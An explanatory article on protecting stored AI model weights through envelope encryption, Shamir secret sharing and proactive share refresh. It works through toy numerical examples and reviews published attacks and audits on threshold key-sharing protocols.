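# Key rotation, share refresh and re-encryption for stored AI model weights

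## What protects a stored model, and what can be changed?

Key rotation means replacing a cryptographic key with a new one. Organizations rotate keys because people with access leave, keys can leak unnoticed, and codebreaking improves over the years a file is stored. Rotation is routine for a few company documents, but it is harder for the stored weights of a large AI model because the file runs to terabytes, copies accumulate, and the developer may have deliberately ensured that no single person can use the key.

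Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. The research organization RAND (2024) identified them as the part of an AI system to guard first, since they are the product of the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids that cost but still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the network's layout, or architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, added that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer no longer controls who uses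 the model or for what.

None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published. As RAND noted, securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. Published models are still useful here because anyone can see how big their files are.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a file or set of files that holds a model's weights and sometimes the state needed to resume training. Its size depends on how many parameters the model has (in practice, how many weights) and how many bytes the developer uses to store each one.

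Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1.56 TB on the hosting site Hugging Face, according to the programmer Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is little more than half a byte per parameter, because the weights are in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits for each weight and one extra scaling byte for every block of 32, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a conversion of the model to another file format, hudabey put 2.72 trillion of the parameters in MXFP4 and the rest in a 16-bit format. With that split, the four-bit values take up 1.36 TB, the scaling bytes a little under 0.09 TB and the remaining parameters about 0.16 TB. The total is 1.6 TB, which matches the published size to within the rounding of the parameter counts.

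At 16 bits throughout, the same model would take 5.6 TB. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro should be about the same size at equal precision. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same count of 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3.

Those files are for running a model. A checkpoint for continuing its training is several times larger because it also holds the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard accounting for Adam, a widely used optimizer. The 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter. Adam also keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of each weight and two running averages of past gradients, which take 4 bytes each and add 12 bytes per parameter. The total of 14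 bytes is seven times the size of the 16-bit model, and *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same multiple as a minimum. For a model of K3's size, the checkpoint would be 39 TB, or 25 times the size of the file that Moonshot published.

Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average for the weight matrices it handles instead of Adam's two, according to *FlashNext-RL* (2026). By the same accounting, this reduces the total to roughly 10 bytes per parameter, or slightly more in practice because Adam usually still handles some parameters. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor with a variant of Muon, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). If it did the same for K3, a full training checkpoint would be about 28 TB.

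A developer needs the optimizer state to resume training, but not to run the model. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential to a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes or noisy updates when it is missing. So a developer may well store checkpoints both with and without the optimizer state for one model, and the two kinds differ in size by an order of magnitude.

A large checkpoint is also rarely one file. Training spreads the weights and optimizer state over thousands of processors, and each processor saves its own piece often. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's jobs stopped 466 times, roughly once every three hours, and 419 of those stops were unexpected failures. Han and colleagues designed their system for such failures. It keeps recent state in a machine's own memory, a second copy in a neighboring machine's memory, and periodic full checkpoints in remote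 storage. Copies therefore exist in several places before anyone makes a backup. Thiergart observed in 2025 that weights were sometimes stored on researchers' laptops as well, though she expected that practice to become less common.

The running example from here on is a 4 TB checkpoint, treated for simplicity as a single file. That is roughly the size of the weights alone for a two-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, or of the full Adam training state for a model with about 290 billion parameters.

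### Two keys and five shares

The checkpoint file needs symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The usual cipher is AES, often with a 256-bit (32-byte) key. The ciphertext is almost the same length as the checkpoint and looks like random noise to anyone without the key. Trying every possible key is infeasible. The key that encrypts the checkpoint is called the data key.

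RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a theft of terabytes is easier to notice and stop. Copying 4 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours. A data key lacks this protection because its 32 bytes fit on a scrap of paper. Encryption therefore reduces the amount of data that must be guarded, but makes that data much easier to carry off.

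Systems commonly encrypt the data key as well, under another key called the root key. This is called wrapping the data key, and the arrangement is called envelope encryption. The wrapped data key is a few dozen bytes long and can be stored next to the encrypted file. To read the checkpoint, a system unwraps the data key with the root key and then decrypts the file with the data key. One root key can wrap the data keys of many checkpoints.

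Organizations often keep root keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and uses them internally. A server sends the module a wrapped data key and, if the module's access rules permit, the module unwraps the key and returns it. The root key never leaves the device in readable form. Whoever administers the module still has a great deal of power, which is one reason to split control of the root key among several people or machines.

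The standard way to split a key is Shamir sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. It uses the fact that three points determine a quadratic, just as two points determine a straight line. The root key is a number k, which is combined with two random numbers a and b to form f(x) = k + ax + bx². The key is the value at x = 0, and the five shareholders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Any three of these shares determine the quadratic and therefore k. The arithmetic runs modulo a prime number p, as LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* explains, so each result is the remainder after division by p. In a toy example with p = 31, k = 20, a = 5 and b = 2, the shares are 27, 7, 22, 10 and 2. The first three shareholders recover the key by computing 3 × 27 − 3 × 7 + 22 = 82, which leaves a remainder of 20. Two shareholders learn nothing about the key, because exactly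 one quadratic passes through their two points for each of the 31 possible keys, and since a and b were random, no key is more likely than another.

In the running example, one data key encrypts the 4 TB file, a root key wraps the data key, and any three of five shareholders can use the root key, so the threshold is three. When the developer needs the checkpoint, three shareholders might enter their shares into a hardware security module, which rebuilds the root key, unwraps the data key and then erases the root key. In other protocols, the shareholders compute the result jointly and nobody ever assembles the root key. The developer can lose any two shares and still decrypt the checkpoint, but if three are lost, the root key is lost too, and so is the checkpoint unless someone has kept the data key or another copy of the weights.

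### Four operations under one name

"We rotated the key" can mean at least four different operations on this arrangement, none of which changes the plain weights.

| Operation | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the shares | All five shares | Root key, wrapped data key, data key, encrypted file |
| Rewrapping the data key | Root key and its shares, wrapped data key | Data key, encrypted file |
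| Re-encrypting the file | Data key, wrapped data key, encrypted file | Root key and its shares |
| Replacing the algorithm | The method used at one layer, and whatever that method produced | The layers that do not use it |

A share refresh replaces the random numbers a and b but keeps the key k, so the shareholders get five new values that encode the same key. Rewrapping decrypts the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long, and encrypts it again under a new root key. Re-encryption is the only one of the three operations that processes the 4 TB of weights.

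Unlike the other changes, replacing an algorithm varies in extent, depending on the algorithm. A new file cipher requires re-encrypting the file. A new wrapping method changes the wrapped data key and usually the root key, but not the file. A new sharing scheme can leave both the data key and the root key unchanged.

"Rotation" is also ambiguous about what happens to old data. A developer can create a new root key or data key, use it for every checkpoint saved from then on, and leave the older checkpoints under the old key. Many people would call that rotation too, although the 4 TB file in the example would not have changed at all. A useful description of a rotation therefore specifies which key is involved and whether old data moves to the new one.

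### What an attacker might hold

Whether any of these operations helps depends on what an attacker already has. In the running example there are six possibilities, and an attacker may hold several at once:

- The encrypted file, perhaps from a backup or from a storage provider. Without a key it is 4 TB of noise.
- The wrapped data key. Since it often sits beside the file, whoever copies one may well have copied the other.
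- Some of the shares. One or two reveal nothing about the root key, and three give it away.
- The root key, which unwraps the data key of this checkpoint and of any other checkpoint that depends on it.
- The data key, which decrypts the file directly, with no need for the root key or the shareholders.
- The plain weights, for instance from the memory of a machine that was running the model. No key is needed at this point.

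An attacker can therefore decrypt the weights with the encrypted file and the data key, or with the encrypted file, the wrapped data key and any three shares. An attacker who takes over a server that has permission to use the root key can also get the data key by having the hardware security module unwrap it, even though the root key never leaves the module.

An attacker who copies the encrypted file in one year and obtains a key in another can still decrypt the file, provided the key matches it. The developer can change the data on its own disks, but it cannot change copies that someone else already has.

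## How can every share be replaced while the key stays the same?

A split key gets weaker with age if its shares never change, because an attacker can collect the three shares needed over many years. One might come from a lost laptop in the second year, another from a hacked server in the fifth and a third from a bribed employee in the ninth. The victims may never notice the first two thefts, and the third lets the attacker reconstruct the key, because all three shares still lie on the same quadratic.

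Cryptographers call this kind of attacker a mobile adversary. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced the idea with computer viruses in mind. Its attacker can eventually infect every machine, but only a limited fraction at any one time, whereas earlier work had capped the number of machines an attacker could corrupt over the whole life of a system. The paper represents the attacker's reach as a fixed number of pebbles, which the attacker can move between machines at the start of each round. A pebble on a machine gives the attacker its memory and full control of its behavior. When the attacker removes the pebble, the machine reboots with clean software and a new source of random numbers, because an attacker who could predict those numbers could work out the secrets the machine creates next.

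A secret stays safe from such an attacker only if stolen shares become useless over time. Ostrovsky and Yung achieved this by adding a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, which changes the shares but not the secret. Their construction protected general computations across a whole network, but it required a lot of extra work. In 1995, *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, simplified it into a protocol for a single shared secret, and most later work on share refresh builds on that protocol.

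### The refresh, step by step

The protocol divides time into epochs of, say, a day or a week, and the shareholders refresh their shares at the start of each one. Nobody plays a special role, and nobody assembles the root key. With a threshold of three, the steps are:

1. Each shareholder picks two random numbers, c and d, and forms the polynomial cx + dx². This has no constant term, so its value at x = 0 is 0.
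2. Each shareholder works out the value of its polynomial at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It keeps the value at its own number and sends the others, encrypted, to the shareholders with those numbers.
3. Each shareholder adds the five values it now has to its old share. The result is its new share.
4. Each shareholder erases the old share and everything else it used in the calculation.

This example works modulo 97, with a root key of 42 and the quadratic 42 + 13x + 8x². The old shares are 63, 3, 56, 28 and 16. Each of the first five rows below shows the polynomial that one shareholder picked and the values it dealt.

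| | For 1 | For 2 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder 1: 11x + 60x² | 71 | 68 | 88 | 34 | 3 |
| Shareholder 2: 45x + 7x² | 52 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Shareholder 3: 80x + 22x² | 5 | 54 | 50 | 90 | 77 |
| Shareholder 4: 3x + 91x² | 94 | 79 | 52 | 13 | 59 |
| Shareholder 5: 75x + 45x² | 23 | 39 | 48 | 50 | 45 |
| Total, modulo 97 | 51 | 67 | 48 | 91 | 2 |
| Old share | 63 | 3 | 56 | 28 | 16 |
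| New share | 17 | 70 | 7 | 22 | 18 |

The five polynomials add up to 20x + 31x², although no shareholder sees that sum. The new shares therefore lie on 42 + 33x + 39x², which still has 42 as its constant term. Shareholders 1, 2 and 3 can check this with the same weights as before: 3 × 17 − 3 × 70 + 7 = −152, which is 42 modulo 97.

Suppose an attacker stole shares 1 and 2 before the refresh and share 3 after it. The same formula gives 3 × 63 − 3 × 3 + 7 = 187, or 90 modulo 97, which is the wrong key. It is off by 48, the amount that shareholder 3 added to its share. The attacker does not know this random amount, so every possible key remains equally likely.

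An attacker who stole all three shares before the refresh can still compute 3 × 63 − 3 × 3 + 56 = 236, which is 42 modulo 97, the root key. Further refreshes won't help, because they don't change the root key.

Herzberg and colleagues proved that an attacker who never holds more than two shares from the same epoch learns nothing, even after visiting every shareholder many times. In their example, a secret must last five years, and refreshing the shares weekly gives the attacker one week instead of five years to break into enough shareholders. Their protocol allows the attacker to control fewer than half of the shareholders in any epoch. Three-of-five sharing fits this limit because two compromised shareholders leave the three honest ones needed to use the key.

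A break-in during the refresh counts against the attacker's limit in both epochs, because the intruder can see the old share and the new one. This rule matters because some well-known protocols that refresh by adding zero become vulnerable when attackers face looser restrictions than those of Herzberg and colleagues, as Nikov and Nikova found. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, later proved the conditions under which such a refresh is secure.

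Shareholders must also replace the keys that encrypt messages between them. An intruder who copied shareholder 3's decryption key along with its share could leave, intercept the next refresh, decrypt the five values and update the stolen share. In the protocol, each shareholder therefore creates a new pair of communication keys at every refresh and signs the new public key with the old private one. An intruder who has the old private key can sign a false announcement, but the real shareholder also sends its own, and the conflict between the two proves that someone broke in.

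### Catching a shareholder who cheats

The steps above work if every shareholder follows them, but a compromised one might not. Suppose shareholder 1 deals values from 5 + 11x + 60x² instead of 11x + 60x². Every value is then 5 too high, and the shared root key changes from 42 to 47. The new shares are consistent with one another, so nobody notices the error until three shareholders try to unwrap the data key, perhaps years later, and fail. By then the honest shareholders have erased their old shares. A compromised shareholder could also send values that don't all lie on one quadratic, so that different groups of three would compute different keys.

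Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with commitments. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret polynomial, so shareholders can check what they receive against it. The version they describe in detail is Paul Feldman's, in which the dealer raises a public number g to the power of each of the polynomial's coefficients, modulo a large prime, and publishes the results.

The toy example can use the prime 389 and g = 16, because the powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps. Exponents therefore follow the same modulo-97 arithmetic as the shares. For the polynomial 11x + 60x², shareholder 1 publishes two numbers:

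- 16¹¹, which is 344 modulo 389
- 16⁶⁰, which is 180 modulo 389

Shareholder 2 privately receives the value 68. Its position is x = 2, so the value should be 11 × 2 + 60 × 4. It does not know 11 or 60, but it can do the same sum in the exponents by computing 344² × 180⁴, which is 6 modulo 389. It then computes 16⁶⁸, which is also 6, and accepts the value.

If shareholder 1 had secretly added the constant 5, shareholder 2 would have received 73. But 16⁷³ is 159 modulo 389, so the check would fail. The published numbers cover only the x and x² terms, so they can't account for an added constant. Shareholder 1 could publish different numbers, but all five shareholders check against the same ones, and only a polynomial with a zero constant term can satisfy every check.

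Recovering 11 from 344 is an example of the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can solve it for numbers this small by trying all 97 possibilities, but no known method solves it in reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

When a dealer first splits the key, Feldman's method requires the dealer to publish g raised to the key itself. Nobody can work back to the whole key, but some information leaks, such as whether it is odd or even. One remedy is to hide the key inside a longer number and share that instead. Another is Torben Pedersen's commitment scheme, which uses a second public number h. The dealer publishes gᶜ × hʳ for each coefficient c, with a new random r each time. Every possible c fits the published number for some r, so the commitment reveals nothing about c, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. To cheat, the dealer would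 need to know which power of g equals h, a problem called a discrete logarithm. A large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms, which would expose the key in Feldman's scheme and allow the dealer to cheat in Pedersen's.

A failed check doesn't show who is lying. Shareholder 1 might have sent shareholder 2 a bad value, or shareholder 2 might be making a false accusation to get shareholder 1 excluded. In Herzberg and colleagues' protocol, shareholder 1 responds by publicly revealing the value and the randomness it used in the encryption. Because the encrypted values were broadcast, the other shareholders can repeat the encryption, compare the result with the broadcast, and run the commitment check themselves. If the value passes both tests, shareholder 2 lied. Otherwise, shareholder 1 did, and everyone leaves its polynomial out of the total. The remaining polynomials still have zero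 constant terms, so the refresh can go ahead. The shareholders also alert whoever manages the system, so that someone can reboot the faulty machine.

### Rebuilding a lost share

An attacker who cannot read the root key might instead try to destroy it by erasing three shares. Shares can also be lost gradually as disks fail and servers reboot. The scheme by Herzberg and colleagues therefore checks for damaged shares at every refresh and repairs them.

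To find damaged shares, every shareholder keeps a list of g raised to the power of each current share. The shareholders can update this list from the published commitments, without seeing one another's shares. Before a refresh, they all broadcast their lists and accept the majority value for each entry. A shareholder whose own entry differs from the majority value needs a new copy of its share.

If three of the others sent the injured shareholder their shares, it could calculate its own share, but also the root key. The protocol prevents this by masking the shares with random polynomials that equal zero at the injured shareholder's position instead of at x = 0.

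Suppose shareholder 5 has lost its new share, 18. The other four each deal a random polynomial that equals zero at x = 5. Say these add up to 91 + 10x + 6x². Its values at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 10, 38, 78 and 33, modulo 97. Each helper adds its value to its share:

| | Shareholder 1 | Shareholder 2 | Shareholder 3 | Shareholder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current share | 17 | 70 | 7 | 22 |
| Disguise | 10 | 38 | 78 | 33 |
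| Sent to shareholder 5 | 27 | 11 | 85 | 55 |

Shareholder 5 finds the quadratic through any three of these numbers and calculates its value at x = 5. Using the first three, that is 3 × 27 − 8 × 11 + 6 × 85 = 503, or 18 modulo 97. The disguise is zero at x = 5, so 18 is its real share. If shareholder 5 calculates the value at x = 0 instead, it gets 36, which is the root key plus the random number 91, so it learns nothing that it did not know before the accident.

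### What ten years of refreshing buys

Suppose each of the five shareholders has a 5% chance of compromise in any year, independently of the others. If nobody refreshes the shares, a stolen share remains useful for as long as the root key does. Over ten years, the chance that a given shareholder is compromised at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance that at least three of the five are is about 32%.

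With a refresh every year, the attacker must compromise three shareholders within the same year. The chance of compromising exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95². Adding the small chances of four or five gives a total of about 0.12% a year, or about 1.2% over ten years. The same figures apply to destroying the key, which also takes three shares, if each refresh repairs any lost shares.

Tasdighi and Alléaume (2026), in *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage*, use the same model to decide how many storage sites a long-lived archive needs, and they too assume that break-ins are independent. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of compromise. They describe a 1% chance of compromise in ten years as a commonly used, conservative value for storage machines that use SGX, Intel's protected-memory technology. At that rate, an attacker would have only about a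 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the key in a decade from five shares that were never refreshed, and refreshing would hardly seem worth the trouble. But they also point to publicly documented attacks on SGX, and a laptop or an employee is surely easier to compromise. The 5% used here is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for the people and machines guarding model weights.

Two other assumptions matter more than the exact rate. The first is that each refresh also removes any intruders, for example by rebooting and reinstalling the machines. An intruder who stays inside a shareholder's machine can read the new share when it arrives. The second is that one break-in doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful if the five shareholders run the same software, work in the same office or rely on the same administrator. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.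 The last two rows add a 1% yearly chance of a single event, such as a flaw in shared software, that exposes at least three shares at once.

| Situation | Chance of losing three shares in ten years |
|---|---|
| No refresh | 32% |
| Yearly refresh that removes intruders | 1.2% |
| Monthly refresh that removes intruders | 0.009% |
| Yearly refresh, but intruders stay | 32% |
| Yearly refresh, plus common break-ins | 10.6% |
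| Monthly refresh, plus common break-ins | 9.6% |

Refreshing monthly instead of yearly cuts the risk from independent break-ins by a factor of more than 100. It does almost nothing against common break-ins, in which the attacker gets all the shares within a single epoch, however short the epoch is. Even a 1% yearly chance of such an event outweighs everything else in the calculation. Once a developer refreshes yearly, making the shareholders more different from one another therefore probably does more good than refreshing more often. *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) describes POTSHARDS, an archive that took this approach by placing each share with a separately administered storage provider.

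### Refreshing the key or refreshing the file

Refreshing a shared root key takes very little communication. Each of the five shareholders sends four 32-byte values, for a total of 640 bytes. Encryption, signatures and commitments bring this up to a few kilobytes. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of shareholders, which would become a burden with thousands of them. *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, by Hemenway Falk, Noble and Rabin, reduces the number of messages by having each participant send values to a fixed number of neighbors instead of to everyone, though this would save little with five shareholders.

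The resources needed are very different if the developer splits the file itself. Shamir's method works on any data, so a developer could cut the 4 TB checkpoint into small pieces and split each piece into five shares, without encrypting the file. No advance in codebreaking could then reveal the stored weights to someone with only two shares. Smith and colleagues call refreshed secret sharing the only approach that protects archives in this way over the long term.

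But each share of the file is as large as the file, so the five shareholders store 20 TB. In a refresh, each one must send every other shareholder a separate random value for every piece. That is 4 TB for each of 20 sender-receiver pairs, or 80 TB. At one gigabit per second, each shareholder would take about a day and a half to send its 16 TB. In *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data*, Subbiah, Ahamad and Blough (2004) warned that refreshing large amounts of data in this way would use substantial resources and cause significant downtime. A slow refresh also weakens security, because an intruder who arrives before it finishes can collect shares from both epochs.

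Subbiah and Blough (2005), in *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, proposed a way to refresh the shares of all stored data at once. The servers share a random number, the system secret U, which no single server knows. For each refresh, they generate a new set of shares of U, and each server adds its share of U to its share of every stored piece. A piece S becomes S + U when a user first stores it, S + 2U after one refresh, S + 3U after two, and so on. The servers count the refreshes so that, when a user asks for the piece, each server can subtract the right multiple of U from its share, using a separate sharing of −U. The user then recovers S.

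The ordinary method refreshes each 32-byte piece of the checkpoint separately, which means 125 billion refreshes. Subbiah and Blough's method needs three, however many pieces there are: one for U, one for −U and one to produce the shares that the servers add to the data. This would cut the share values sent over the network from 80 TB to under 2 KB. Each server still has to read and rewrite its own 4 TB, but it can do so locally. Storing data takes more traffic, because every new piece needs its own sharing of U. For the checkpoint, that again means about 80 TB, but only once. Subbiah and Blough considered this worthwhile for archives, where users write rarely and the system refreshes often. They analyzed only attackers who read data without tampering with it.

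However, the scheme has a serious weakness, even against attackers who only read data. Each server adds the same number to all its shares, so the differences between them never change. Suppose server 3 holds 10 for one piece and 25 for another. If it adds 48 to both, it has 58 and 73, which are still 15 apart. An attacker can therefore copy the shares on servers 1 and 2 one year and those on server 3 the next, then combine the three differences to get the difference between the two pieces, as if no refresh had taken place. By repeating this for every piece, the attacker recovers the whole file except for one unknown 32-byte number. An attacker who can guess a single piece, such as part of a standard file header, can work out that number and then the rest of the file.

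Subbiah and Blough give a proof that a user with access to some pieces cannot learn others. It relies on the shares of different pieces being uncorrelated. That is true when the servers first store them, but the proof does not account for the differences that survive each refresh. Adding separate random values to each piece would solve the problem but would require sending all that data again.

SAFE, the system that Tasdighi and Alléaume study, cuts the traffic in another way. One machine with a protected area in its processor generates all the random values and sends each storage site its own set. For the checkpoint, those values come to 20 TB instead of 80 TB, but every shareholder must trust the central machine. Processing is also slow. With three-of-five sharing, Tasdighi and Alléaume report 130 seconds to split, refresh and reconstruct 30 MB on a desktop processor. At that rate, 4 TB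 would take about 200 days. Faster code and more processors would shorten this a great deal, but refreshing a 32-byte key requires neither. For model weights, encrypting the file and splitting only the key into shares is far more practical, as long as the cipher isn't broken.

### Refresh in newer systems

Software that can create a split key needs little more to refresh one. *Key Refresh*, a documentation page for one such system, describes running the key-generation protocol again with every participant's secret set to 0, then adding the new shares to the old ones.

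Designers are now applying share refresh to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist quantum computers. The method carries over easily because neither Shamir's sharing nor adding shares of zero relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Only the encrypted channels and the commitments need replacing.

Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *PIVOT*, apply share refresh to a private lookup service. Several servers share a key, and together they turn a user's disguised query into a value that unlocks one entry in an encrypted database. At each refresh the servers deal polynomials with zero constant terms, as Herzberg and colleagues did. The key stays the same, so the operator does not have to re-encrypt the database, just as a refresh would avoid re-encrypting a 4 TB checkpoint. Sharma and Srivastava expect that the commitments PIVOT uses can be built from post-quantum methods. PIVOT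 also gives each epoch a public certificate, and servers reject any request that names the wrong one. This prevents servers from accidentally mixing old and new shares, which gave 90 instead of 42 in the example above. The design is still some way from practical use because the paper does not supply an efficient method for the proofs that servers must attach to their answers.

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) is closer to working software. Its scheme splits the signing key for ML-DSA, the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, and an appendix describes how to refresh the shares by adding shares of zero. In Kao's implementation, three of five shareholders can produce a signature in 5.8 milliseconds with the help of a trusted coordinating machine, and existing software can verify the signature without modification. A refresh does not change the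 public key, so the people checking signatures do not need to know about it.

All of these protocols assume that honest shareholders erase their old shares. Because erasure is hard to guarantee, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) investigated whether refresh could work without that assumption.

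## What must go right for a share refresh to protect anything?

On ordinary computers, a refresh cannot work unless the shareholders erase their old shares. In the example, any three of the old shares (63, 3, 56, 28 and 16) still give the root key, 42. If the shareholders keep their old shares, an attacker can break into three of their machines years apart, take the first-epoch share from each, and compute the key.

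A cleverer classical protocol would not help, because three shareholders must be able to recover the key from what they hold in the first epoch, whatever form the shares take. If their machines keep everything, that information is still there years later. Encrypting the old shares makes no difference, because a machine that keeps everything also keeps the key to decrypt them.

### Shares that expire by themselves

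*Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues, 2026) showed that quantum computers offer a way around this. A classical machine can always copy its data, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, and using such a state can destroy it.

The construction by Cojocaru and colleagues has two main ingredients, one-shot signatures and witness encryption. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) defines a one-shot signature as a scheme with an ordinary public key and a quantum secret key. The secret key can sign only one message. Witness encryption uses a puzzle instead of a key, so that anyone with a solution can decrypt the message. The construction needs a stronger version, extractable witness encryption, in which anyone able to decrypt must know a solution.

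Suppose solving the puzzle requires decryption requests signed by three of the five shareholders. Signing the move to a new epoch uses up a shareholder's quantum key, so that shareholder can no longer sign requests in the old epoch. An attacker who breaks in later may find every old file on the machine but cannot produce the signatures needed to open them.

The shareholders exchange only classical messages, so they don't need a quantum network, but they do need quantum computers that can preserve a delicate state until it is used. The cryptographic assumptions are also strong. The first one-shot signature scheme relied on an oracle, an idealized black box that everyone can query but nobody can look inside. In 2022, nobody knew an efficient way to build extractable witness encryption. *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* (2022) proposed a substitute in which blockchain participants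 hold shares of a secret and refresh them, but with classical refresh, this would again require erasing old shares. For now, a developer has to make sure that old shares are erased.

### Where old shares survive

Servers must delete more than their old shares. Sharma and Srivastava also have them erase the values they received during the refresh, the randomness behind their old commitments and any temporary data. In the example, shareholder 3 received 88, 4, 50, 52 and 48, including the value it dealt to itself, which add up to 48 modulo 97. If it deletes its old share but keeps those values, an intruder who finds the new share, 7, can subtract 48 modulo 97 to get the old share, 56.

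Copies also survive in places that the refresh software doesn't reach:

- **Backups of hardware security modules.** Organizations make them because a broken module would otherwise take its keys with it. A backup from before the refresh contains the old share.
- **Snapshots of virtual machines.** A snapshot records the disk and often the memory as well, and the company that runs the servers may take snapshots on its own schedule.
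- **Paper.** Someone has to fetch the old printout from the safe and shred it, and must know about any photocopies.
- **Flash storage.** Solid-state drives and USB sticks spread wear by writing new data to fresh cells. When a program overwrites a file, the old contents may remain in the original cells for some time.

Software often doesn't erase secrets as thoroughly as it should. Applications that follow the instructions for *robust tss lib*, a library for splitting signing keys, overwrite the old share in storage, but a flash drive may still hold a readable copy. Least Authority audited a demonstration of FROST, another way of signing with a split key, and listed "No Zeroization of Secret Data" among the issues. Zeroization means overwriting a secret as soon as a program has finished with it.

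Backups of old shares add more risk the longer shareholders keep them. With yearly refreshes and a 5% yearly chance of compromise for each shareholder, the chance that an attacker collects three shares from the same epoch during that epoch is about 0.12%. If every shareholder keeps backups for two more years, each set of shares is exposed for three years, and the chance rises to 2.3%. If the backups go back to the beginning, the ten-year risk is 32%, the same as without refreshes. These figures assume separate break-ins. If one backup system copies all five shareholders' machines to the same storage every night, a single break-in there can expose all five shares.

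The simplest precaution is not to back up individual shares, since the other shareholders can rebuild a lost one. A developer who finds that too risky can encrypt each share under a key that exists only inside a chip that can reliably erase it. Backups then contain only encrypted shares, and the chip replaces its key at every refresh, so only a few bytes in one known place need to be erased.

### Changing over together

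Shareholders must erase their old shares soon enough to keep them from a thief, but erasing them too early can destroy the key. In *Attacking Threshold Wallets*, Aumasson and Shlomovits (2021) described a flaw of this kind, which they called "forget and forgive" and had reported the year before. It affected cryptocurrency wallet software that splits a signing key so that several devices must cooperate to spend money.

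The flaw was in the resharing protocol, which gives a group of shareholders new shares of the same key. Each shareholder checked the values it received and, if they were all valid, overwrote its old share with the new one. If any was invalid, it stopped and kept the old share. One malicious participant could therefore send valid values to some shareholders and invalid values to the rest, leaving some with new shares and others with old ones.

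Suppose shareholder 1 does this to the root key. Shareholders 2 and 3 get valid values, switch to their new shares, 70 and 7, and erase the old ones. Shareholders 4 and 5 get invalid values and keep their old shares, 28 and 16. Recovering the key takes three matching shares, and each pair has only two. Combining the shares of 2, 3 and 4 gives 6 × 70 − 8 × 7 + 3 × 28 = 448, or 60 modulo 97, instead of the key, 42. Even all four shares together can't recover the key, because the old and new quadratics have the same constant term but different coefficients for x and x². That leaves five unknown numbers and only four shares to determine them, so every possible key is consistent with what the honest shareholders hold.

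Shareholder 1, however, can keep both its old share and its new one and complete either pair. It can demand a ransom, or disappear and leave the key lost for good. Aumasson and Shlomovits noted that in some cases an attacker who isn't a shareholder can cause the same effect by corrupting selected messages on the network. A wallet's owner would lose money, and in the running example the 4 TB checkpoint would be unreadable unless another copy of the data key or the weights exists.

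The library's developers added a final round in which every new shareholder confirms success, and nobody saves a new share until all the confirmations arrive. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) found that this works only if everyone receives the same confirmations. In its example, four shareholders with a threshold of three admit a fifth, who is malicious. The newcomer confirms success to two of them and reports failure to the other two. The first two delete their old shares and the other two discard their new ones, so the group is split again and neither pair can reach the threshold on its own.

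The confirmation round is also easy to break by accident. *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation* (Hess, 2023) reviewed a patch for a different vulnerability in a version of the same library. The patch used the confirmation round to check an additional proof, so a shareholder could once again discover a problem after others had finished. The programmers fixed this by adding another round. Hess noted that a general solution requires Byzantine consensus, in which honest participants reach the same decision even if others lie. As of 2026, AnvoIO's *tss-lib*, a descendant of the same code, leaves reliable broadcast to application developers and suggests that participants compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the messages they received. In July 2026, its developers fixed a flaw that allowed someone to bypass an authentication check during resharing.

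Even if the shareholders agree on who has finished, a refresh fails if the shares are unusable. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how one participant can secretly raise the threshold. In the running example, shareholder 1 would deal values from a polynomial with terms up to x⁵ instead of x². The constant term is still zero, and every value passes the commitment check, but the summed polynomial now has six coefficients, so five shares cannot determine it. Shareholders can defend against this by counting the commitments, since a quadratic with no constant term should have exactly two.

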